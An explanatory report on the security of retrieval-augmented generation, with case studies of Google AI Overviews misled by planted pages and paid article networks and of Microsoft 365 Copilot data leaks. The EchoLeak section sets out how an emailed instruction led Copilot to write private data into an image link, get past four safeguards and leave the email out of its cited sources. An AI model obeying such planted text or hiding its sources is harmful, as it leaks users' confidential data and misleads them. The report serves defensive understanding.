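# Deploying retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems before their vulnerabilities are known

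## How RAG systems work and where they can fail

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model. Software searches a collection of documents for material relevant to the question, then gives the model both the question and the material, and the model uses them to write its answer. The method goes back to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which combined a search component with a text-generating one and trained the two together.

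Without retrieval, a language model answers from what it learned in training. It has no access to today's share prices or a company's internal rules, and when someone asks about them it may produce a fluent but wrong answer, which engineers call a hallucination. RAG lets the model use documents that can be updated without retraining it. If a company revises its leave policy, it replaces the file, and the assistant can point to the file it used.

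The form of RAG that reaches the most people is probably the AI summary that search engines place above their results. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read such summaries, 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Figures for use inside companies are scarcer. The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI. Of the respondents, 38% used RAG and 21% had retrained a model on their own data, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Most of these insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage, so the 38% probably includes many trials that no customer has used.

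### One question, from file to answer

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how long parental leave lasts. By then, software has already gathered the company's files and cut them into passages, the units that the system indexes and retrieves. It has also turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and stored these lists in a database. Texts with similar meanings get lists that are close together. The whole searchable collection is called the corpus.

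When a question comes in, the same software also turns it into an embedding. A component called the retriever compares this embedding with that of every passage and selects the *k* passages that match best. The system copies those passages into the prompt, alongside the question and the developer's standing instructions, such as to answer only from the documents supplied. The language model, called the generator, then writes the answer. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence in eight steps. Many products add further steps, such as reordering the selected passages before the generator receives them.

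Two formulas, given by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, cover the whole process. Retrieval is

$$R(q, \mathcal{D}) = \mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

where *q* is the question, 𝒟 is the corpus of *N* passages *D₁* to *D_N*, *E* is the function that produces embeddings, and σ is a similarity score. Generation is

$$y = F(q, R(q, \mathcal{D}), P)$$

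where *P* stands for the developer's instructions, *F* for the generator and *y* for the answer.

Suppose a toy corpus has three passages, each embedding has only two numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands), and the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). Each passage's score is the dot product of its embedding and the question's, calculated by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results.

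| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Current leave policy: 20 weeks | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| B. Leave policy of 2019, since replaced: 12 weeks | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 |
| C. Canteen opening hours | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

With *k* = 2, the generator receives passages A and B but not C. A and B give different figures for the same thing, and the generator has to choose one. The score σ does not help, because it measures how closely a passage matches the query's topic, not whether the passage is true, current, or written by someone with the authority to set leave policy.

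Suppose someone adds a passage D that states a false figure and scores 0.98. The top two become D and A, and B drops out. One more such passage would push out A as well, and the correct policy would never reach the generator. None of this requires changing the model, the instructions or the question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the central problem of RAG security. Anyone who can write to the corpus can influence the answers, but only if the planted passage scores high enough to be retrieved and the generator relies on it over whatever else it receives.

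Write access often extends beyond an organisation's list of authorised editors. Anyone who can save a file to an indexed shared folder has it. If the assistant searches email, so does anyone who can send the company a message. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. If the system searches the open web, anyone who can publish a page has write access.

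### Evidence and instructions in one stream

Passage D was a false statement, but a passage can also contain an order, and the generator cannot reliably detect that the order comes from the wrong person. It receives the developer's instructions, the question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that every token passes through the same attention mechanism (the operation that lets each part of a text affect how the model processes the rest), with no built-in mark to separate an instruction from a document.

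*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration in which Howard and his collaborators gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. The printed page showed five questions and an optional challenge. One version of the file had another problem in its text layer, hidden from a human reader but readable by software that extracts the text. Both assistants solved the hidden problem, although they had noticed something odd about the document. The demonstration did not use a retriever, but a retrieved passage enters the prompt in the same way.

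Earlier systems also had security flaws because they mixed data with commands. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new standard in the 1980s stopped this by moving the signals to a separate channel. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database engine treats the input as data, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models allow no equivalent protection, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can put markers around retrieved text, label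 it as untrusted or add a warning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to prove that it could not. They imagine an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest error rate this observer can reach is

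$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9 the observer still errs 5% of the time, and only a TV of exactly 1 brings the error to zero. For single tokens the overlap is certain, since a word such as "write" has the same embedding in an order as in a report. For the model's later internal states, which also reflect context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it, so the result is more conditional than the paper's title suggests. It also says nothing about how rare the errors could become.

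The theorem does not cover designs in which a program outside the model controls what the system may do. Such a program can stop an assistant from sending an email on a stranger's orders. It can do much less to protect a RAG system that only outputs answers, because the generator writes those answers itself.

The rate of failure depends heavily on the model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to follow instructions planted in material the models had to read. Every model failed at least some of the time. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system gives the output the attacker wanted, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly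 what action they had to provoke, which real attackers seldom do, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not as real-world frequencies.

Later models have done better on some tests. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Progress is uneven across the market, however. On *INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark that includes older and smaller models, attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs. These tests used different attacks, mostly on agents that operate tools, so their percentages do not transfer directly to a system that only answers questions. But they show that a developer who picks a cheaper or older generator may be accepting a much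 higher risk.

### Errors, attacks and leaks

Some failures happen without an attacker. The retriever may return the 2019 leave policy instead of the current one, or the generator may misread an accurate passage. Ordinary documents also contain text that looks like an instruction, such as a to-do note or a formatting hint left in a draft. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) describes such leftovers as a common source of real failures.

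Corpus poisoning means placing false or harmful documents where the retriever will find them, as with passage D. The generator then works as its developer intended, but with bad evidence. Tran and colleagues also describe planted documents that the retriever returns only when a question contains a particular trigger, so a tester who asks ordinary questions would see nothing wrong.

In indirect prompt injection, the planted document contains instructions, and a model that reads it follows them. David C gives the example of a candidate's CV with hidden text that instructs a recruitment assistant to approve the application. A filter that looks for commands would miss a poisoned passage that simply gives parental leave as 40 weeks, because the passage contains no commands. Xu and colleagues caution that detecting injected instructions does not by itself prevent corpus poisoning.

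A RAG system can also leak the contents of its corpus to people who should not have them. An assistant with access to the whole personnel folder might quote a colleague's salary to anyone who asks. A system can also leak information without quoting anything. In membership inference, an attacker works out from the system's answers whether a given document is in its corpus. Arzanipour and colleagues define this as a game in which a referee flips a coin to decide whether to pick a document from the corpus or from outside it. The attacker asks the system a question, sees the answer and the chosen document, and guesses whether the document came from the corpus. Blind guessing is right half the time, so an attacker who reliably does better has learned something about the corpus. If the corpus holds the records of patients on a particular treatment, a correct guess about one record reveals that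 person's diagnosis.

Finally, planted passages can lead the generator to refuse legitimate questions. The employee who asked about leave then gets no answer, and there is no false statement to notice and correct. Xu and colleagues class this as a failure of availability, alongside failures of integrity (wrong or manipulated answers) and confidentiality (leaks). They add that any of these can lead to an unsafe action when a person or another program acts on the output.

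### Known in general, undiscovered in particular

A vulnerability can be "known" as a weakness class or as an instance. A weakness class is a general kind of flaw, such as SQL injection. An instance is one exploitable case of it in a particular product, such as a form on a specific website that passes its input to the database unchecked. A class can be public for years while instances of it remain undiscovered in products in daily use. Security researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but David C says the attacks peaked only around 2010, when much of the web relied on databases and few sites had protected themselves. Pant and colleagues date the discovery of buffer overflows, in which overlong input ends up running as program code, to the 1970s and estimate that containing them took roughly three decades.

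The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, so this class of vulnerability was already public when any later RAG product was released. The developer could still be unaware of the particular file type, connected mailbox or display feature through which planted text could do damage in that product. Fixing one specific flaw doesn't eliminate prompt injection as a whole. SQL injection had a cure that developers could apply everywhere, but David C sees a good chance that prompt injection will never have one.

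The exposure window is the time from a system's release until the developer fixes a given weakness in it. If a company releases an assistant on 1 March, a researcher reports a leak on 1 September and the company fixes it on 1 October, the window is seven months, and the company may not have known about the leak for the first six. The window starts at release because an attacker may have found the leak before the researcher reported it. A weakness that the developer fixes before release has no exposure window. The harm depends on the window's length, how many people used the system during it and whether anyone exploited the weakness.

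David C warns that if developers build generative AI into most applications without designing for prompt injection, a wave of breaches may follow like the one SQL injection caused. The warning rests on the broader claim that finding weaknesses before a system reaches many users limits the harm they do and shows engineers what to repair. Testing that claim against actual releases and experiments requires details of what the developer knew at release, how many people were exposed, who found the fault, how long it stayed open, what damage was documented, and what work came out of the discovery.

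## Google's AI Overviews: errors at launch and planted pages, 2024 to 2026

AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results, are a RAG system. Google's ranking software retrieves pages from the open web, and a customised version of its Gemini model writes the summary, normally with links to its sources. In May 2024 Google announced that everyone in the United States would get the feature. People did not have to ask for it, and many may not realise that a model wrote the text. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that the feature spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 by 2025, and puts its audience at more than 2 billion people. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives a later figure of 2.5 billion a month.

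### The launch in May 2024

Before launching AI Overviews, Google ran red-teaming exercises, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It also evaluated answers to samples of typical queries and tried the feature on a proportion of live search traffic. Soon after the launch, people shared screenshots of absurd answers on social media, including advice on how many rocks to eat and a recommendation to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. About two weeks after the announcement, Google published a blog post on what had gone wrong.

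The rocks answer came from a data void, a topic on which little good content exists. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any pages discussed the question seriously. A maker of geological software had republished a satirical article on the subject, so the system used that article and presented the satire as fact, with an accurate link to the page.

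The system presented a sarcastic forum post about pizza as a cooking tip, although pizza is not a data void. Google also admitted that in a small number of cases the model had misread an ordinary web page. In the first two examples, by contrast, the generator reported its source correctly, and the error came from the source.

Some of the screenshots used as evidence against Google were fake. Google said that many were, including some about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. The screenshots are therefore a poor guide to how often AI Overviews failed.

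Google made more than a dozen technical changes and described some of them. It improved detection of nonsensical queries, restricted overviews on queries where they had not proved helpful, and refined the conditions for showing them on health topics. It also limited the use of satire and humour as sources, and limited user-generated content in answers that could offer misleading advice. These changes keep bad material away from the generator or suppress the answer, but they don't give the generator a way to check whether a page is true.

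In its defence, Google wrote that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". This is partly convincing, because a sample of typical queries will not contain a question that nobody asks, and rarer failures take more tests to find. But red-teamers can start from the corpus, collect satirical articles and ask the questions that those articles pretend to answer. Google described data voids in its post as a familiar problem in search, so this type of weakness was known at release, even if nobody at the company had anticipated the question about eating rocks. Google gave no numbers from its pre-launch tests and said only that accuracy was on par with featured snippets, an older feature that shows an extract from a web page.

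AI Overviews probably showed the rocks and glue answers for two weeks or less. Users found the faults, and Google did not identify anyone in its post as having followed the advice.

### How often the answers are wrong

In the same post, Google gave one safety figure. It had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries for which an overview appeared. A violation is an overview that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules.

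The New York Times got a much less favorable figure from Oumi, an AI start-up it asked to check the overviews' accuracy. The Star reprinted the newspaper's report as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions for testing language models. It examined 4,326 searches in October 2025, when the overviews ran on Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved them to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

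Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the answers. Among the correct answers, the share without full support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. Combined with the accuracy results, this means the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%, even though a larger share of answers was correct.

The errors were of several kinds. In one, the evidence was poor. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the system answered 1987 instead of 1986. One of its three links led to a Facebook page that did not mention the opening, another to a travel blog with inexact information, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another, the error arose after retrieval had worked. When asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the system linked to the right website, which lists him, but stated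 that there was no record of his induction.

Google said the analysis had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so a high failure rate is expected. The same search can produce different answers seconds apart. Oumi did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

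These objections make the 9% error rate a less reliable estimate for everyday searches. They matter less for the improvement in accuracy from 85% to 91%, because Oumi used the same benchmark both times.

The figures on support are also uncertain, because Oumi used its own AI model, HallOumi, to judge whether answers were supported. Agnoli and colleagues later compared the verdicts of a public version of HallOumi with those of human coders on 100 statements. They disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those the humans found support that HallOumi had missed. The true share of unsupported answers in Oumi's tests may therefore be lower than 56%. If HallOumi made this mistake equally often in both rounds of tests, the share still rose between them.

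Two academic audits in 2026 used different questions and defined failure differently. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected overviews for trending US searches over 40 days and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench, a set of health questions for which physicians have written marking criteria.

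| Measurement | What counted as a failure | Counted per | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | Violation of content policy | Unique live query with an overview | Fewer than 1 in 7 million |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Wrong answer | SimpleQA search | 9% |
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, spring 2026 | Claim without support in the cited pages | Claim, trending searches | 11.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Specific inaccurate or harmful claim that physicians had warned against | Overview on a question with such a warning | 22.2% |

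Google's figure and Oumi's can both be right, because Google counted content policy violations and Oumi measured factual accuracy. A wrong opening year for a museum, for example, breaks no content policy. Google counted each distinct query once, however many people typed it, and could count only the violations it found. It did not say whether the advice about rocks was one of them.

### Why 9% of all searches is the wrong sum

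The New York Times multiplied Oumi's 9% error rate by Google's total traffic, which is more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. The result is about 51 million an hour, so the newspaper stated that Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The trade press repeated the claim, for instance in Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*.

The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, but most searches probably do not. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery submitted 55,393 trending queries and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. The marketing firm BrightEdge found overviews on about 48% of the queries it tracks, according to Search Engine Journal's *AIO Citations Diverge From Rankings, Bing Rewrites Rules*. The total would be about 7 million wrong answers an hour at the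 13.7% rate and about 25 million at the 48% rate.

Even these lower totals are based on the assumption that the overviews fail on everyday searches as often as on SimpleQA, which nobody has shown. The error rate could be lower on easy questions and higher on news. In the newspaper's opening example, a man in Toronto asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview stated that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a news article about it. Google has the query logs needed for a proper estimate but has not published one.

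### Health questions

In September 2026 Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and got overviews for 96.4% of them, so the limits Google placed on health topics in 2024 did not prevent overviews for many questions of this kind. The overviews earned 38.2% of the points available under HealthBench's physician-written criteria and lost more points for omissions than for errors. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped its head, and the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake that appeared in none of the pages it cited.

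For some questions, the criteria included avoiding a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that physicians had anticipated, and 22.2% of the overviews on those questions contained it. Because the percentage covers only those questions, it is not the rate for health searches in general. The questions averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search. GPT-4.1 marked the overviews, though in an earlier check it agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another.

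An earlier audit, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), used questions closer to ordinary searches. It examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy and found medical safeguards in only 11% of the overviews. Neither team followed the people who read such answers, so neither could tell whether the risky advice injured anyone.

Agnoli and colleagues also found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. In Oumi's tests, some correct answers had no supporting link. An overview can also accurately repeat a false source, as with the advice to eat rocks, which is all that someone planting a falsehood needs.

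### A hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain deliberately filled a data void. Lily Ray, a search consultant, had told him that companies were influencing AI answers simply by publishing articles about themselves. Germain put a page on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, and cited a made-up contest in South Dakota. He said in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours.

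The false ranking appeared in AI Overviews, Google's Gemini app and ChatGPT, but not in Anthropic's Claude, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. Gizmodo could not tell whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick up the page. The experiment needed no hidden text or instructions to the model. Nobody else had written about the subject, so no other pages competed with Germain's for retrieval.

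A second attempt, by Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider, failed. She published a rival page that ranked her first, but the AI answer still named Germain. By then several other pages mentioned his title, including his own BBC article, which explained that it was invented. Germain thinks this coverage is probably why her attempt failed. If he is right, a page that debunks a claim can help keep it in AI answers, because it contains the same names and words as the original.

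When Gizmodo repeated the hot-dog search, Google's overview no longer named Germain, and ChatGPT described his victory as misinformation. But he had also invented a ranking of traffic police by hula-hooping skill. During the Scientific American interview, after his BBC article had appeared, the interviewer searched for the ranking and got an overview that presented two of the fictional officers as real. Planted pages could still mislead AI Overviews 21 months after the launch.

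Google told the New York Times that its ranking and safety systems keep out the overwhelming majority of spam, and that most such examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That description fits the hot dog example, but Germain also found problems with searches that people do make. For queries about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey, or the best companies for holding gold in a retirement account, the answers drew on press releases from companies that ranked highly in them. A brand of cannabis gummies had got AI answers to describe its products as free of side effects.

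The experiment shows that one ordinary page can be enough to plant a claim when no other page competes with it, but it gives no success rate. Controlled experiments such as PoisonedRAG test the harder case, in which planted passages compete with true ones. The commercial examples matter more for users than the hot dog example, but Germain did not count how many people saw them, and neither he nor Gizmodo identifies a customer who lost money or fell ill.

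### A new rule, and lists that rank their own author first

On 15 May 2026 Google changed the opening of its spam policy, which had defined spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate search systems into ranking content highly. The new text, quoted by Search Engine Land, adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". PPC Land (2026) points out that the update clarified that the existing rules cover AI answers and added no new ones. Under the policy, Google uses automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers to look for violations, and may rank offending sites lower or remove them from results.

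Like the repairs of 2024, this approach changes the corpus and not the generator. It also depends on detection. Several of the practices the policy describes leave technical traces, such as hidden text or pages that show search engines and readers different content, but a plainly written page with a false claim leaves none.

The best-documented target is the self-ranking list, an article in which a company ranks the best products of some kind and puts its own first. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray examined 100 queries for business software on three dates between April and June 2026. About 80 produced an overview. These overviews cited 323 self-ranking lists, and in 224 cases (69%) the overview did not recommend the company that wrote the list. It often recommended competitors lower on the same list.

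Ray had a higher figure by October. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that companies that ranked themselves first were missing from the recommendations in 83% of the AI answers that cited their lists. The overviews were also citing such lists less often, as the title says. The 83% is not strictly comparable with Ray's earlier figure because it is a share of answers, as Rijo describes it, rather than a share of lists. Rijo also points out that Ray has a commercial interest, because she sells advice to companies that Google has penalised.

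Ray believes that Google now separates the pages it cites from the brands it recommends, and that well-known brands benefit. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that small companies have always been missing from most answers. Ray's measurements begin only in April 2026, so they cannot show whether omission was less common before then. A high rate of omission also doesn't prove that the tactic fails, because a company that appears in 17% of the answers citing its list may still be better off than it would be without the list.

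Other measurements suggest that the lists still have some effect. The firm Scrunch found that AI recommendations of self-ranked brands rose from 4% to 7% (Rijo, 2026, *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds*). Companies' own lists have also gained a median of 38% in traffic from ordinary search since January 2026, when Google appeared to demote many sites that published them (Rijo, 2026, *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion*).

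Publishing new lists and observing the results is a better test. Ahrefs' *9 AI Search Myths, Debunked by 15 Million Data Points*, a sponsored article, describes such an experiment with 34 self-promotional lists and 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot. One list promoted Ahrefs' own conference, but 43% of the answers recommended a competitor's event instead. The experiment did not include AI Overviews.

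All of these people measured what companies gain or lose. None of them tested whether the recommended software is any good, which matters more to a buyer. An answer that leaves out a self-promoting company may still rely on what that company wrote about its rivals.

### A network of paid articles

Germain worked alone, but *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) maps a commercial operation in generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of getting clients into AI answers. A GEO vendor writes promotional articles and publishes them through accounts it controls on platforms where AI assistants look for material. This hides who is behind the articles, whereas a self-ranking list carries its author's name.

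Such accounts do not reveal that they work together, so Tang and colleagues started with accounts they knew had published paid articles. They found these by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor and noting which accounts published them. They then collected the accounts' other articles, used a language model to pick out the names of likely clients, and searched the platforms for more accounts that promoted the same names. They added an account to the map if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination: promoting several clients, using titles that matched another account's, or posting about a client on the same day as other accounts. They repeated the process until searches turned up few new accounts.

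This produced 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms, Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai. Tang and colleagues analysed 1,985 of them and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotion. The median account on Bilibili had nine followers, but the articles needed few direct readers because they could reach people through the assistants that retrieved them.

The estimated size of the network could be too high or too low. The search missed accounts that never used a known client's name in a title, and it may have included accounts that were not part of the network. When a human annotator checked 72 accounts, the rule had correctly accepted 60 of the 65 that belonged to the network, but it had also accepted five of the seven that did not. Seven accounts are too few to estimate how often the rule wrongly accepts an account.

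To see whether the articles reached users, the team questioned nine assistants, including AI Overviews. Nine questions asked for recommendations in product categories that the network promoted, and the answers cited 1,580 different pages that the team could retrieve. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of these pages. Adding likely copies on other websites raised the share to 7.2%, and adding every page that named the relevant client raised it to 20%, though that last figure includes genuine news coverage. For AI Overviews alone, the three shares were 2%, 3% and 13%, compared with 18%, 22% and 38% for Baidu's assistant Wenxin.

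A second set of questions covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns. Answers named the client 52% of the time and a leading competitor 68% of the time. For AI Overviews, the figures were 59% and 71%. Clients that published more articles did not appear more often, and some had independent coverage that could explain why they appeared. Tang and colleagues therefore describe an association and do not claim that the articles caused the recommendations.

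Assistants treated the material from one campaign differently. Articles in the network promoted a bicycle brand as the "king" in a supposed traditional hierarchy of makers. Wenxin repeated the claim in two of three runs, and Gemini repeated it from one of the articles. AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

The network could cause harm because it promotes health products and financial services, which account for 17% and 14% of the promotional articles for its lesser-known clients. The assistants did not always repeat the advertising uncritically. Of 25 answers about the reliability of one stock-advice firm, 19 mentioned that regulators had penalised it. Tang and colleagues did not study users, so they did not measure how many people had received promotional answers, bought a product because of them or lost money.

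The network also came to rely less on ranked lists, which made up 50% of its articles on Bilibili in December 2025 and 18% by September 2026. In March 2026, Chinese state television had used such lists to show how a GEO service got assistants to recommend a fictitious product. Tang and colleagues cannot tell whether the vendors were avoiding detection or their clients wanted something else. Either way, a filter that looked only for ranked lists would have caught a shrinking share of the network's articles.

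Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants treat near-identical articles from coordinated accounts as one source, however many websites carry them, and consider an account's history before using its pages. They have not yet tested either measure in a working assistant. Checking answers against their sources would not help, because an answer that accurately repeats a planted article passes the check.

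## Microsoft 365 Copilot: data leaks found after release

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a RAG system that answers employees' questions from their organisation's own material, including the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history. It puts confidential files into the prompt, so a stranger who gets text into the same prompt can instruct the generator to send them the files' contents. AI Overviews draws on public pages, so a planted page there can mislead people but can't expose anything secret. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the best-known leak, that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

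### From the first paper to the latest repair

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products, two of which had leaks of this kind. Devine (2023), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot is generally available*, announced the release of the version for organisations on 1 November 2023. Microsoft had already given tens of thousands of people at customer companies early access to it. The consumer version opened in public preview as Bing Chat in February 2023 and left preview on 1 December, according to Microsoft (2023).

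Greshake and colleagues published the first paper on indirect prompt injection in February 2023, eight months before the release of Microsoft 365 Copilot. They showed that text hidden in a web page could make a chatbot override its developer's rules. In August 2024, *ConfusedPilot*, by RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, applied the idea to Copilot. It showed that a planted document could corrupt Copilot's answers and that a cache used in retrieval could leak confidential text.

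Security firms then found four flaws through which the two assistants could leak data to an outsider. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, discovered EchoLeak, and Ravia (2025) describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The data-security firm Varonis discovered the other three and described them in *Reprompt* (2026) and *CoSnitch* (2026), which concern the consumer version, and *SearchLeak* (2026), which concerns the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the dates when EchoLeak was reported and fixed, and BeyondMachines gives those dates for Reprompt.

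| Date | Event | Product |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | First paper on indirect prompt injection | Chatbots in general |
| 1 November 2023 | General release | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| 1 December 2023 | General release | Consumer Copilot |
| August 2024 | *ConfusedPilot* appears | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| January 2025 | Aim Labs reports EchoLeak to Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| May 2025 | Microsoft completes the repair of EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
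| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft and Aim Labs disclose EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| 31 August 2025 | Varonis reports Reprompt | Consumer Copilot |
| December 2025 | Varonis reports CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot |
| 13 January 2026 | Microsoft repairs Reprompt | Consumer Copilot |
| 4 June 2026 | Microsoft announces SearchLeak, already repaired | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| 18 August 2026 | Microsoft repairs CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot |

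EchoLeak and SearchLeak both affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, but EchoLeak needed no click, while SearchLeak worked only if the victim clicked a link. Microsoft's entry for EchoLeak, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), lists user interaction as "none" and gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives SearchLeak a score of 6.5, though Microsoft still rated it critical.

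The two attacks also delivered their instructions differently. EchoLeak depended on planting a document in the corpus, in this case an email containing the instructions, which Copilot then retrieved. SearchLeak needed no planted document because its instructions were part of the link, which opened Copilot's search page and ran them as if the victim had typed them. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and files as instructed.

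### How EchoLeak worked

Suppose an outsider sends an employee an email, which joins the corpus when it reaches the mailbox. Some days later, the employee asks Copilot how a project is going. The retriever selects a passage from the email that matches the question, along with internal files about the project. Ravia's team had written its test email to match a range of ordinary workplace questions, so the attacker did not have to guess the employee's exact question.

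The generator now has the question, the private files and the attacker's instructions in one sequence of tokens. It follows the instructions by picking out sensitive information and writing it into a web address in the answer. When the answer appears, the employee's software automatically tries to load an image from that address. The request carries the information to the attacker's server, and the employee sees at most a broken image.

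The attack could expose anything in the prompt, including earlier messages in the conversation and any document Copilot had retrieved. It could not reach files that the employee had no permission to open. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open the email or follow a link. However, the employee did have to ask Copilot something that caused it to retrieve the email.

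### Why four safeguards failed together

Microsoft had placed safeguards at several stages of this process. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but Ravia's team easily got the email past it because the email read like a request to its human recipient. A filter removed external links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses. One of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch other pages on request, and it relayed the data to the attacker. Copilot also normally names the documents behind an answer, but the generator followed an instruction to leave the email out.

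Layers of this kind protect much less against a patient attacker than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose four independent safeguards each stop 90% of attempts. A random attempt gets past all four with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. But an attacker who can test the safeguards one at a time needs about ten attempts for each, or 40 in total. Aim Labs worked in much this way. The first version of its attack required the victim to click a link, and a later one to accept an invitation. The team kept working until the attack required neither.

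Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The classifier was probabilistic, but the link filter and the list of approved addresses were fixed rules, and they failed too. A fixed rule guarantees protection only in the cases it covers, and these rules covered fewer cases than their designers had assumed. Naming sources was the weakest of the four defences because it depended on the generator, which the attacker already controlled.

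Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers. According to Reddy and Gujral, who worked from public information and did not reproduce the attack, Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming external content. The patches also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts.

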